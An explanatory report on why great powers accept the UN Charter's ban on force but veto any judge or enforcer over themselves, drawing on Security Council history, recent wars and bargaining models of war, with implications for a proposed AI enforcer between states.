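# Why Great Powers Refuse Binding Limits on the Use of Force, and What That Means for an AI Enforcer

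## What international law says about force and who enforces it

International law forbids states to attack one another. Nearly every state has accepted this ban by joining the United Nations, including the five permanent members of its Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. These five are the great powers that matter most for this report, which defines a great power as a state that others cannot compel by force without losses they would find unacceptable. Each of the five is legally bound not to start wars, but nobody can make it comply.

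The question has come up again because some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) propose giving an AI system authority to act for several states in detecting and stopping breaches of agreed rules. Such a system would most need the consent of the states that have kept human institutions from holding that authority over them.

International law starts from sovereignty, a state's claim to have final authority over its own territory and to owe only the obligations it has accepted. Within a country, by contrast, a legislature makes the law, an executive enforces it, judges oversee the executive, and the law applies to people whether or not they have individually accepted it. The legal scholar Cai argues in *The UN Security Council* that people within a country broadly agree on building a hierarchy of law above politics, whereas power politics pervades the law between states. A state can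 still give up some of its freedom by treaty, and that commitment is legally binding even if no one can judge the state's conduct or compel it to comply.

### What the Charter requires

The United Nations Charter, which governments agreed at San Francisco in 1945, is the treaty that governs war. Article 2(4) bans members from "the threat or use of force" against the territory or independence of any state. The article concerns relations between states, so it does not cover civil wars, and it contains no exemption for a good cause.

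Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence. A state that suffers an armed attack may fight back, alone or with allies, until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. It must report its actions to the Council immediately, but it does not need permission first. Each state therefore decides initially whether it is under attack, and other states have disputed some of these decisions.

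The other lawful basis for force is authorisation by the Security Council, under a system of collective security in which all members undertake to act together against any member that attacks another. A weak state then doesn't need an army as strong as its neighbour's, provided the neighbour expects the other members to respond to an attack. Under Articles 24 and 25 of the United Nations Charter, members give the Council primary responsibility for peace and agree to carry out its decisions. Article 39 empowers it to determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It can then cut off the offender's trade, communications and diplomatic relations (Article 41) and, if that would not be enough, take military action (Article 42). Article 43 committed members to provide troops to the Council through special agreements, but they never concluded those agreements,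 so the Council depends on states willing to fight.

On paper, these powers are extraordinary. In *UN Security Council*, the political scientist Hurd (2016) calls the resulting legal hierarchy revolutionary, because governments that had recognised no higher authority accepted the Council's, with no appeal or judicial review. The Council has used its authority to order Iraq out of Kuwait and to require every country to criminalise raising money for terrorism.

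The veto determines which states are exposed to enforcement by the Security Council. The Council has five permanent members and ten elected for two-year terms by the General Assembly, where every member state has one vote. Under Article 27(3) of the United Nations Charter, a substantive decision needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". A single permanent member can therefore defeat a draft by voting no, even if the other fourteen members support it. Procedural decisions need nine votes from any members and cannot be vetoed.

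A permanent member can abstain and let a decision through without endorsing it. Read literally, "concurring" might seem to require all five to vote in favour, but the Council has never followed that reading for long. According to The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, the British representative announced in August 1947 that he would abstain and did not want his abstention to count as a veto, and the Council's president replied that this was already the accepted reading.

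*Living with the Veto* (2026), by Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council, counts 320 vetoes up to the end of 2025. Russia, including the Soviet Union before it, cast 155 of them, the United States 94, Britain 30, China 21 and France 18. The other two were cast in private meetings whose official communiqués did not name the member responsible. Permanent members also use the veto to protect friendly states. Most American vetoes have protected Israel, and Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria since 2011. The count understates the veto's effect because sponsors often do not put a draft forward if they expect a veto, as the same organisation's *The Veto* (2024) explains.

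### Rule, judge and enforcer

A state can give up its freedom to attack to different degrees. It can accept a *rule* against force, an outside *judge* to decide whether it has broken the rule, and an *enforcer* with the means to make it stop. It can accept the rule without accepting the other two, just as amateur tennis players accept that a ball over the line is out but call their own lines.

The UN Charter makes the Security Council both judge (Article 39) and enforcer (Articles 41 and 42), and the veto applies to both roles. The Council can impose obligations on all 193 UN members, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* explains, but 188 of them have no veto. Those 188 members are subject to a rule against force, a judge and an enforcer, at least when the five permanent members agree. A permanent member is subject to the same rule, but the Council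 can judge it or act against it only if it chooses not to use its veto. This raises the question of why great powers accepted a rule against force but mostly refused a judge and an enforcer.

### One case, from complaint to veto

If a permanent member invades its neighbour, the neighbour can bring the matter to the Council under Article 35, and the Council can meet the same day. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is the clearest recent example of how the Council then responds.

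The Council held emergency meetings on 21 and 23 February, and Russia announced its "special military operation" during the second. Two days later, the members voted on a draft by Albania and the United States, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Ending Ukraine Crisis* records. The draft would have deplored Russia's aggression as a violation of Article 2(4) and decided that Russia should immediately cease its use of force and withdraw completely. Eighty-one states co-sponsored it, according to Security Council Report's *S/2022/155* (2022). Russia held the Council's rotating presidency that month, and Ukraine's representative protested that Russia could not properly preside over a matter in which it was directly involved.

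Eleven members voted in favour, Russia voted against, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. The draft had two more votes than it needed, but it failed because Russia, as a permanent member, could veto it. A vote against by one of the ten elected members would not have blocked it. Russia's legal obligations therefore did not change.

Russia vetoed a resolution that would have judged its conduct and ordered it to withdraw, before anyone had proposed sanctions or troops to enforce that order. The sponsors had already weakened the text to win votes. They had removed a reference to Chapter VII, the part of the Charter that allows military enforcement, and a formal finding that Russia had committed acts of aggression, according to PBS's *United Nations Security Council holds meeting as Russian invasion of Ukraine continues*.

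Norway's representative objected that Russia should not have voted at all. She had a point, since Article 27(3) also obliges a party to a dispute to abstain. Security Council Report cites eight cases of members obeying this clause between 1946 and 1951, and a scholar's count of 16 failures to obey it between 1952 and 1990. In March 2026, Liechtenstein and 13 other states sought to revive the clause by circulating a draft General Assembly resolution that would define "party to a dispute" (Security Council Report, *In Hindsight*, 2026). But the duty to abstain applies to decisions on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, not to coercive decisions under Chapter VII. If members always obeyed it, the Council could criticise a permanent member and recommend terms, but that member could still lawfully veto any sanctions or military action against itself.

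Ukraine's supporters then went to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Council can send a deadlocked matter there by a procedural vote, and it did so that month. On 2 March 2022 the Assembly adopted a resolution deploring Russia's aggression. The resolution was something like a judgment by Russia's peers, and it had some practical results. For example, the Assembly later recommended an international register of war damage, which the Council of Europe created in 2023. But the Assembly can only make recommendations, so it cannot oblige Russia to leave or anyone else to act.

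The remaining ways around a Security Council veto all depend on the Council or its permanent members. If a state wins a case at the International Court of Justice and the loser ignores the judgment, the winner may turn to the Security Council under Article 94 of the United Nations Charter. The General Assembly may expel a member that persistently violates the Charter, but only on the Council's recommendation. Amending the Charter to remove the veto requires ratification by all five permanent members.

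So the legal process stops at the veto, but the United States, the European Union and others still put pressure on Russia by imposing their own sanctions. These made the war more expensive for Russia, but they were voluntary, whereas collective security was supposed to oblige all states to take part. The Council finally adopted a resolution on the war in February 2025, which mourned the loss of life and implored a swift end to the conflict (United Nations, 2025). Russia vetoed an amendment that would have reaffirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity.

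### The exemption is deliberate

Russia has used the veto most often, but other permanent members have also used it to block resolutions against their own or their allies' use of force. Britain cast its first veto on 30 October 1956, during the Suez crisis, in which it and France attacked Egypt. In December 1989 the United States, Britain and France vetoed a resolution condemning the American invasion of Panama.

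In February 2026 the United States and Israel struck Iran. In April, China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that the strikes lacked its authorisation and clearly violated the UN Charter, according to *UN Security Council's actions must not grant license to use of force*, from China's state news agency, Xinhua. The United States can veto any Council resolution that adopts this view, whether or not it is correct.

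Permanent members can also block the experts who gather evidence. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American draft that would have kept a panel of experts monitoring sanctions on Iran for another year. The draft had 11 votes in favour, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). The permanent members disagree about whether the sanctions are still in force, and no higher authority can settle the question. Britain, France and Germany say they restored the sanctions in 2025 under a clause of the 2015 nuclear deal, while Russia and China say the sanctions lapsed for good in October 2025. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto, and it debated this one on 1 October. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) notes that the Assembly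 could not override the veto.

People who know the Council well tend to regard this as deliberate. Douglas Wilson is a British government lawyer who served at the UK mission to the United Nations from 2009 to 2013. In the Lieber Institute's *A UK Perspective on the Use of Force*, he writes that the Charter lets permanent members excuse themselves from the Council's authority, which he calls "a feature and not a bug". Hurd agrees that the design is deliberate but is much more critical of it. He says the great powers built the Council to impose their shared wishes on everyone else, and added the veto so that it could never be used against them.

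Wilson defends the Council by arguing that it exists to prevent wars between major powers, and that there have been none since the Korean War. The historian David Bosco, whose findings Cai summarises, similarly concluded that the Council helped the great powers avoid sustained fighting with one another, but found that it largely failed to keep the peace elsewhere. It is hard to establish that the Council kept the great powers from fighting. Wilson concedes that one could dispute the causation, and nuclear weapons are an obvious rival explanation. The Council's failure elsewhere is much easier to show, since it authorised only two sanctions regimes during the Cold War, against Southern Rhodesia and South Africa.

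A rule with no judge to apply it still affects how great powers behave, at least in what they feel obliged to claim. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it claimed self-defence rather than a right to conquer. Britain's ambassador replied that Russia's only act of self-defence was its vote against the resolution. Self-defence is the usual claim. Wilson, writing for the Lieber Institute, observes that when governments tell the Council about their own military action, they do so almost exclusively in letters under Article 51, the UN Charter's self-defence provision.

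## Force as a last resort: what states claim to keep

Governments that go to war usually call it a last resort. The phrase has three meanings, and a war can fit one but not the others.

### Three meanings of last resort

In just war theory, the branch of ethics concerned with when war is permissible, last resort is a moral condition. A government may fight only after it has tried the peaceful alternatives that had a reasonable chance of working. The word "reasonable" matters because a government can always send another envoy or wait another month. The philosopher Michael Walzer has pointed out that nobody could ever meet the condition if it meant trying everything.

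The nearest legal equivalent of last resort is necessity. A state that claims self-defence must show that it faced an armed attack and had no peaceful way of stopping it. The classic wording comes from the dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, insisted that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still argue about how close an attack must be before a state may strike first. But the test applies to a particular attack and the ways of stopping it, so a government can't pass it just by showing that years of diplomacy have failed.

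"Last resort" can also mean that a state with an army can still fight if talks fail. The state has this option whether or not war would be justified, just as a trade union may be able to call a strike whether or not the strike would be fair or legal. Both sides in a negotiation know about the option of war even if neither mentions it.

The UN Charter restricted states' right to use force as a last resort but left them able to use it. Article 51 requires no advance permission, so the government that wants to fight is also the first to decide whether it is acting in self-defence.

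A state can decide for itself that its use of force is justified, but the Security Council can later reject that claim. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council condemned the invasion within hours and later authorised other states to reverse it, as the legal scholar Chesterman recounts in *Untied Nations?* (2025). A permanent member can veto any such finding against itself, so its own decision is usually final.

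### The pact of 1928

Great powers used to claim the right to decide when to use force more openly. On 27 August 1928, fifteen governments, including those of the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, signed a pact in Paris in which they renounced war as an instrument of national policy and promised to settle their disputes peacefully. The *Kellogg-Briand Pact 1928* (1928) called for "a frank renunciation of war" in its preamble. It had no exception for self-defence, no judge and no penalties.

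France had wanted the treaty to include an explicit exception for self-defence. Frank Kellogg, the American secretary of state, thought this unnecessary because he considered self-defence implicit in every treaty. In a note to the British government that June, Atherton (1928), an American diplomat in London, repeated Kellogg's position that each state "alone is competent to decide whether circumstances require recourse to war in self-defence". Kellogg also opposed any agreed definition of self-defence, because an unscrupulous government could too easily arrange events to fit it. He left public opinion to judge each state's claim and expected the world to applaud a state with a good case.

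His worry about definitions was reasonable. In August 1939, the day before Germany invaded Poland, German agents staged a fake Polish attack on a radio station at Gleiwitz. But there was no agreed definition for Germany to exploit, so leaving one out did not prevent the pretext. Sellars, who has studied the legal history of self-defence, calls the American reservation "swingeing". James Shotwell, an American historian who had campaigned for the pact, considered it the real reservation to the whole treaty.

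In a note of 19 May 1928, the British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, wrote that "certain regions of the world", which he did not name, were of special and vital interest to British peace and safety. He regarded protecting them as self-defence and accepted the Kellogg-Briand Pact only on the understanding that Britain kept its freedom of action there. Hansard's *Great Britain and United States Treaties* records that when a member of parliament asked him to name the regions, he replied that he did not think it desirable to add to his general statement. When another member asked on 25 June, a junior minister referred him to an earlier refusal (Hansard, 1928). Observers generally assumed that Chamberlain meant Egypt and the Suez Canal, but his vagueness let Britain decide later what the reservation covered.

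Chamberlain added that the United States had comparable interests, evidently meaning the Monroe Doctrine, the 1823 American warning to European powers to keep out of the Americas. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee also saw the doctrine as part of American self-defence. The Senate then approved the pact by 85 votes to 1.

Scholars still disagree about the legal effect of these notes. Takó (2023) finds that some treat them as reservations, which change what a state owes under a treaty, while others treat them as interpretative declarations, which only explain how a state reads it. A court with the necessary power could reject a state's interpretation, but no court had that power in 1928. When Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, it said it was acting in self-defence.

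A court finally ruled on the claim at Nuremberg, where the victorious Allies tried Germany's leaders after the Second World War. The case concerned Germany's invasion of Norway in 1940 and produced the first thorough post-war treatment of self-defence, according to *Remembering the Caroline*. The defendants argued that Germany had to forestall an Allied landing and that, given the reservations of 1928, Germany alone could decide whether an invasion was necessary. The judges applied Webster's *Caroline* test and found that Germany had not acted to forestall an imminent landing. They also rejected the claim to sole judgment, reasoning that international law could be enforced only if someone other than the attacker eventually investigated and ruled on such claims.

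That ruling rejected the argument that a state is the final judge of its own self-defence. But the Allies applied it only to the countries they had defeated. The Soviet Union, which supplied two of the eight judges and alternates, had invaded Finland in 1939. Bunck and Fowler (2019) defend the pact against its poor reputation in *The Kellogg-Briand Pact*, partly because the pact gave the prosecutors much of their legal basis. That was a real achievement, but it came only after Germany had lost the war.

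### What the five claim now

In place of notes like Kellogg's, permanent members now issue official texts that name interests they would use force to protect and leave the government to decide when one is in danger.

China's position on Taiwan comes closest to a textbook last resort. Under Article 8 of China's 2005 Anti-Secession Law, the state "shall employ non-peaceful means" if separatists bring about Taiwan's secession in fact, if major incidents occur that would lead to it, or if the possibilities for peaceful reunification are "completely exhausted". The cabinet and the Central Military Commission decide and report to the legislature's standing committee. In an August 2022 white paper, the Chinese government again declined to renounce force, calling it a last resort "under compelling circumstances". Neither text defines when the possibilities for peaceful reunification are exhausted,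 so Beijing could declare that condition met after any failed round of talks.

China regards Taiwan as a Chinese province, and the UN Charter's ban covers force between states, so China can claim a right to use force there without invoking self-defense under Article 51. Some lawyers reply that the ban also protects a territory that has governed itself for decades behind a settled boundary. In the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, the US Congress called any attempt to decide Taiwan's future by other than peaceful means a threat to the peace of the western Pacific. Anyone enforcing a ban on attacking other states, including an AI system, would therefore have to take a side on Taiwan's status first.

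The American list of interests is much longer. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) includes among its "core, vital national interests" keeping hostile foreigners from owning key assets in the Americas, keeping Indo-Pacific sea lanes open, and ensuring that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, "drive the world forward". A country could fail to secure most of these interests without coming close to an armed attack on its territory. The administration does not promise to fight for each of them, but the list shows how broadly a state can define "vital" for itself.

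The strategy also revives the Monroe Doctrine. Under a "Trump Corollary", the United States will deny outside powers military positions and control of strategic assets in the Western Hemisphere. The administration says it has a "predisposition to non-interventionism" and wants a "high bar" for justified interventions, but it also says a country with so many interests cannot rigidly adhere to non-interventionism. It promises to keep American choices "free of outside interference", which leaves no room for an outsider to judge whether an intervention meets that bar.

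The White House justifies its plans for drug cartels much as a just war theorist might. It argues that relying on law enforcement alone has failed for decades, and therefore endorses lethal force "where necessary". Even if policing has failed, lethal force would qualify as self-defence under Article 51 only if drug smuggling counted as an armed attack.

Russia's military doctrine of 2014 allows it to use its armed forces to protect Russian citizens abroad. Russia can widen this permission by issuing passports to people in other countries, as it did in large numbers in eastern Ukraine from 2019. In its nuclear policy, Russia calls the use of nuclear weapons an extreme and compelled measure. Until November 2024, it reserved a nuclear response to a conventional attack for cases in which the state's existence was at risk. President Putin then lowered the threshold to a critical threat to the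 sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus. Russia's claimed territory includes Crimea and four other regions that most states regard as Ukrainian.

Britain and France have narrower policies, but they too leave the boundary vague. British governments say they would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances of self-defence", including the defence of NATO allies, and deliberately do not specify when or how. In a speech in February 2020, President Macron said that France's nuclear forces protect its "vital interests", which he did not define. He added that France might give an aggressor a single nuclear warning. This vagueness makes sense because an adversary who knew exactly where the line was could safely go right up to it. It also means nobody outside the government could check whether an attack had crossed the line.

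International law is least settled when a state's survival is at stake. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using them would be lawful in that case.

### How the claims have worked in practice

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its campaign against ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. Yugoslavia had not attacked a NATO member, and the Security Council had not authorised force. Britain argued that states may legally use force in exceptional cases to prevent an overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe. Russia replied that this violated the UN Charter, but only China and Namibia joined it in voting for a resolution to condemn the bombing. In 2000, however, the developing countries of the Group of 77 rejected a right of humanitarian intervention, saying it had no basis in the Charter. In his account of the Council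 for the Lieber Institute, the British government lawyer Douglas Wilson concedes that only a few other states share Britain's view.

An independent commission initiated by the Swedish government called NATO's intervention in Kosovo illegal but legitimate. It found that diplomatic options had been exhausted but that the UN Security Council had not approved the bombing. If the commission was right, NATO broke the law even though it met the moral condition of last resort.

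The United States, Britain and Australia used a different argument for invading Iraq in 2003, claiming that the Council had already authorised force. In 1990 it had allowed states to use force to free Kuwait, and in 1991 it had set disarmament terms for a ceasefire. The three governments said Iraq's breach of those terms revived the 1990 authorisation. France, Russia and Germany replied that the decision to go back to war belonged to the Council. Their position had some support from American and British assurances to other members in November 2002 that the latest resolution contained no automatic trigger for war.

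Britain's official inquiry, under John Chilcot, reported in 2016 that the government had joined the invasion of Iraq before exhausting the peaceful options for disarmament, and that military action at that time "was not a last resort". UN weapons inspectors had not finished their work when the UN withdrew them shortly before the invasion.

Russia's case for invading Ukraine in February 2022 depended on two self-declared republics in Ukraine's east. Russia recognised them as states on 21 February, signed treaties of assistance with them, and three days later invoked Article 51, claiming to defend them. Putin also alleged a genocide there and cited NATO's expansion as a threat. Most governments replied that the republics were part of Ukraine, so there was no foreign state to defend. Chesterman notes that Putin also cited Kosovo as a precedent and calls this meretricious, though NATO had given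 him the example.

In bargaining, force is a last resort in the sense that a state can turn to it when talks fail, as Russia did. In December 2021 Russia published draft treaties demanding that NATO stop expanding and pull its forces back from eastern Europe. NATO refused the main demands, and Russia invaded Ukraine. Being able to use force when the talks failed gave Russia no moral or legal justification for doing so.

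On 22 June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. It told the UN Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence of Israel and to stop Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon. Israel had begun the fighting on 13 June, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again, so the American claim depended on whether Israel's attack was lawful. Israel argued that Iran was close to a bomb and that it would have no later chance to act. In March 2025, however, the American director of national intelligence had testified that her agencies did not believe Iran was building a weapon. Russia and China condemned the American strikes as violations of the UN Charter.

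In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. The United States sent the Council another Article 51 letter, but Finucane (2026), a former State Department lawyer, judged in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* that it failed to identify a legal basis for the attack. The United States later blockaded Iran and attacked neutral ships to enforce the blockade. Finucane and Ingber (2026), in *Blockade and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter*, argue that these attacks point to American violations of the Charter against four countries.

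Iran's foreign minister, Araghchi, answered the American case in *Why US attacks on Iran violate international law?* that November. He points out that Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and argues that if each state could attack on its own assessment of a possible future threat, the ban on force would mean little in practice. He is not a neutral witness, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. He also cites the president of the International Law Association's American branch, who called the attack unlawful in March. The Tribune's *Araghchi asserts Iranian right to self-defense* reports that Iran reserves its own right to fight in self-defence within the limits of international law. Iran would first have to judge for itself whether it had stayed within those limits.

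The war was also hard to defend as a moral last resort. In the German Marshall Fund's *The US National Security Strategy Turns One*, J.C. Lintzenich is broadly sympathetic to the strategy but lists Iran among the White House's own choices and calls these "not unavoidable surprises".

The United States has attacked boats it suspected of carrying drugs, and in January 2026 it seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. American officials presented the seizure as a military-supported arrest of an indicted man. Under the UN Charter, however, an American arrest warrant does not entitle the United States to send forces into another country without that country's consent. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, soon described the operation as the apparent start of the Trump Corollary, but cautioned that it was too early to treat the strategy as a blueprint. Lintzenich says the boat strikes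 and Maduro's removal showed resolve, but wants Congress to examine whether they were legal. Congress can restrain a president, but the United States would still be judging its own use of force.

China is the exception among the three strongest members. It has not fought a major war since 1979, when it invaded Vietnam and called the operation a counterattack in self-defence. The UN Charter might partly explain its restraint, but the government may also have judged that no war since then was worth the risk.

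### Do legal excuses show that the ban works?

The governments in these cases all gave reasons for what they did, mostly legal ones, which defenders of the ban on force find encouraging. When the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States in 1986 for using force against Nicaragua, it said that a state confirms the rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to an exception. Russia recognised two republics before invading Ukraine, which it would not have needed to do if the ban meant nothing.

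The argument shows that governments accept that the rule exists, but a government can accept that a rule exists, break it, and invent an excuse. To show that the ban constrains great powers, we would need evidence that it changes what they do.

Some evidence supports this. In 2003 the head of Britain's armed forces demanded a clear assurance that invading Iraq would be lawful, and the attorney general had to provide one before British troops went in. Wilson observes in his account for the Lieber Institute that governments often avoid telling the Council about interventions in civil wars that they base on the host government's consent. They may be silent partly because they expect a weak legal case to do them some harm. But in both examples, the law did not stop governments that had decided to intervene.

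The best evidence that a ban on war can work is the decline in conquest. In *The Internationalists* (2017), the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro found that states conquered territory about once every ten months in the century before the Kellogg-Briand Pact, but only about once every four years after 1948. They credit the outlawing of war, which meant that other states no longer recognised a conqueror's title to territory. Nuclear weapons and the growing difficulty of ruling a hostile population could explain part of the decline. Still, the pattern fits a ban that leaves states with less to gain from war, even when nobody can stop them from starting one.

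Legal excuses can also weaken the ban, because the next government can reuse them, as Putin did with those made for Kosovo. Chesterman mentions a more cynical suggestion from the legal scholar Eric Posner, that international law looks effective only because it requires what states would do anyway, like a law requiring people to eat at least once a day. The ban on force does not fit that description, because great powers sometimes badly want to use force, and in those cases they have broken the ban.

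Great powers have suffered little when an outsider called their use of force illegal. After the invasion of Iraq, Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, agreed with a reporter that the war had been illegal. According to Chesterman, the main result was a new low in the UN's relations with the United States.

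## What a strong state loses in bargaining when it gives up force

Criticism does a great power little harm. An enforcer that could stop it from fighting would do more, even if the state had no plans to fight, because the possibility of war affects what it can get by negotiating. Economists use the term outside option for what a party can get if it leaves a negotiation. Between states, this includes what each side expects from war.

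The usual way to analyse this comes from the political scientist Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so two governments that can foresee its likely result should prefer to agree on something similar beforehand and save the lives and money. Fearon asked what stops them, and his model also gives a way to estimate how much a strong state would lose by giving up force.

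### Two states divide 100

Suppose two states, A and B, are dividing something worth 100, such as a disputed territory. If they fight, A has a 0.7 chance of winning, the winner takes everything, and each side loses 10 in the fighting. A can expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from war, and B can expect 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. Together they can expect 80, because the war destroys 20.

Any peaceful split that gives A more than 60 but less than 80 is better for both states than war. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range. Where the two states settle within it depends on things like who makes the last offer. If A can credibly make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can demand almost 80, since B would get only 20 by fighting.

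The example assumes that:

- both states know A's chance of winning and what war would cost each of them;
- they can split the territory at any point between 0 and 100;
- each values a 70% chance of getting 100 exactly as much as a certain 70;
- each government acts like a single person who bears all of the country's costs.

Fearon's result does not need the assumption about risk in quite that form. If the states dislike gambling, the bargaining range gets wider.

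If an enforcer can reliably stop either state from attacking and freezes the split at 50/50, A gets 50 when it could have expected 60 from war. A therefore loses at least 10, and it loses 30 if it could otherwise have bargained B down to 20. If the enforcer instead freezes the split at 70 for A and 30 for B, each state is 10 better off than it could expect to be from war. A might still have hoped to bargain up to 80, but it has no reason to prefer fighting.

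How much a strong state loses by giving up force therefore depends on which terms the enforcer protects. A would lose a lot under an enforcer that treated the two states as equals, but not under one that deferred to A's strength. Nothing in the model makes the 70/30 split fair. B may have owned the whole territory to begin with, and the enforcer would then be protecting what A gained by threatening B.

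The enforcer in this example also never fails or falls under anyone's control, which no real state could take for granted. A ban on war would also change the fallback in every later negotiation, as some people have objected online, so A would give up more than its position in one dispute.

### When one side is getting stronger

A fixed 70/30 split suits A as long as its chance of winning stays at 0.7. The value of the deal changes if both sides expect A to grow stronger. Powell (2006) studies this kind of case in *War as a Commitment Problem*. A commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit both sides but fails because one of them will later have a reason to break it.

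Now suppose A and B divide 100 every year, indefinitely. A's chance of winning a war is 0.7 this year, and both know it will rise to 0.85 next year and stay there. Each state values a gain next year at 90% of the same gain this year (a discount factor of 0.9), so 100 a year forever is worth 1,000 today. A war settles the split for good and costs each side 10 a year from then on. A makes every demand, and B can only accept it or fight.

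If B fights this year, it can expect 300 − 100 = 200, and A can expect 700 − 100 = 600. If B waits, a war from next year on would be worth only 15 − 10 = 5 a year to it, so A could demand 95 a year and B would accept. The most A can offer B to prevent war now is the entire 100 this year. B would then get 100 now plus 5 a year from next year, which is worth 45 today. That total of 145 is less than the 200 B can expect from fighting this year, so B attacks.

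A doesn't want this war. It would promise B 30 a year forever, but B knows that A could break the promise next year and that nobody would stop it. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* makes the same point. Both states would prefer a guarantee to fighting, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant. An enforced 70/30 split would give A 700 and B 300, while war gives them 600 and 200, so the stronger state loses 100 because nobody can hold it to its promise.

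A preventive war is one that a declining state starts to avoid its future weakness. Fearon stresses that such a state fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it expects no attack. In 1914, for example, German leaders worried about the growth of Russia's army. Even without attacking Germany, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans and endangered Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but Fearon considers such a promise "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". This fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon doesn't claim that it caused the First World War by itself, since they initially hoped Russia would back down.

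The same difficulty can make a weak state refuse a small concession. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. He then invaded. If Stalin had been able to bind himself not to press for more, he might have got the islands without a war.

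A third version involves surprise. Suppose A would win with probability 0.85 if it struck first but only 0.55 if B did. A would then need at least 75 not to strike first, and B would need at least 35. With only 100 to divide, no split would satisfy both. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight but cannot trust each other without an effective sheriff. He doubts the extreme case is common, because states that fought in 1914 had lived in peace for years with the same weapons.

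### How much depends on the assumptions about timing

B's decision to attack depends heavily on A making all the later demands. If B made the offers instead, from next year it would have to give A only 75 a year, which is what war is worth to A, and could keep 25. Even if they kept to the 70/30 split this year, peace would then be worth 30 + 225 = 255 to B. War is worth only 200 to B, so it would have no reason to attack.

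According to Powell, war follows no matter how the two sides bargain if the rise in what one side could get by fighting exceeds the total that war would destroy. In the example, fighting next year would be worth 750 to A, or 675 in today's terms, which is 75 more than the 600 it could get by fighting now. Because that increase is less than the 200 a war would destroy, some way of bargaining could keep the peace without an enforcer.

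If A's chance of winning rose to 1 instead of 0.85, the increase would be 210, and B would attack no matter who made the offers. Some people expect a jump about that large from artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations to the period before one state develops ASI and concludes that together they create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. The arithmetic supports this only if the rival believes that its defeat would be nearly certain once the other state had ASI, and that it can still fight effectively before then.

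Two other simplifications matter less, or have the opposite effect. The example subtracts the cost of war every year, whereas Fearon subtracts it only once. His method makes war less costly, and B still attacks, because fighting is worth 290 to it and peace at most 226. The assumption that war settles the split for good is harder to defend. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory explains why fighting starts but not how fighting solves the commitment problem, unless one side destroys the other. If a defeated A could rebuild and resume its rise, an attack would be worth less than 200 to B, and waiting would be relatively more attractive.

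### Satisfied powers and rising powers

The rising state can do even better than an enforced 70/30 split if its rival does nothing. It can take 70 this year and then demand 95 a year, which is worth 70 + 855 = 925 today.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| B attacks this year | 600 | 200 |
| Enforcer freezes 70/30 | 700 | 300 |
| No enforcer, B does not attack, A demands 95 from next year | 925 | 75 |
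| Enforcer holds A to 70 this year and 80 a year afterwards | 790 | 210 |

If A is confident that B won't attack, it will refuse the freeze, because signing would leave it 225 worse off. On these figures, A should accept the freeze only if it thinks B is more than about 69% likely to attack otherwise, and few rising powers are likely to be so pessimistic. The result holds even if B, rather than A, makes the later offers, because A would still get 745 by waiting, which is more than 700.

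Powell calls a state dissatisfied if it would rather fight than live with the status quo. A satisfied state whose power is declining has the most to gain from a freeze, because the enforcer protects a share that the state could soon no longer defend. In the table, the freeze is worth 300 to B, four times what B would get if it did nothing while A grew. A rising state will see the same proposal as an attempt to lock in the terms while its rival is still strong.

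A freeze can also turn a satisfied state into a dissatisfied one. This year A prefers a deal worth 70 to a war worth 60. Next year war would be worth 75 to it, so the deal would no longer be enough. The enforcer would then have to hold A to the deal just when A was strongest.

One solution is to let the terms change. If the enforcer allowed A 70 this year and 80 a year afterwards, A would get 790 in total and B 210, and both would still do better than in a war this year. A would never come to prefer war. The enforcer would still have to stop it from demanding 95, but A would gain only 15 a year instead of 25 by breaking the deal.

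In practice, the two states would not know the schedule in advance. A treaty would need some way of revising its terms, and somebody would have to judge how power had shifted. If stronger states got better terms, each state would have a reason to arm, but if they didn't, rising states would have a reason to leave. Clever drafting can't avoid this problem, since any rule for revising the terms has to set how much to reward strength.

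European governments once handled this problem without an enforcer. Fearon describes the practice of compensation, in which other powers expected a state that gained territory to let them make gains too, which gave them less reason to start a preventive war. This arrangement could harm weaker countries. Russia, Prussia and Austria kept the balance among themselves in the late eighteenth century partly by dividing up Poland.

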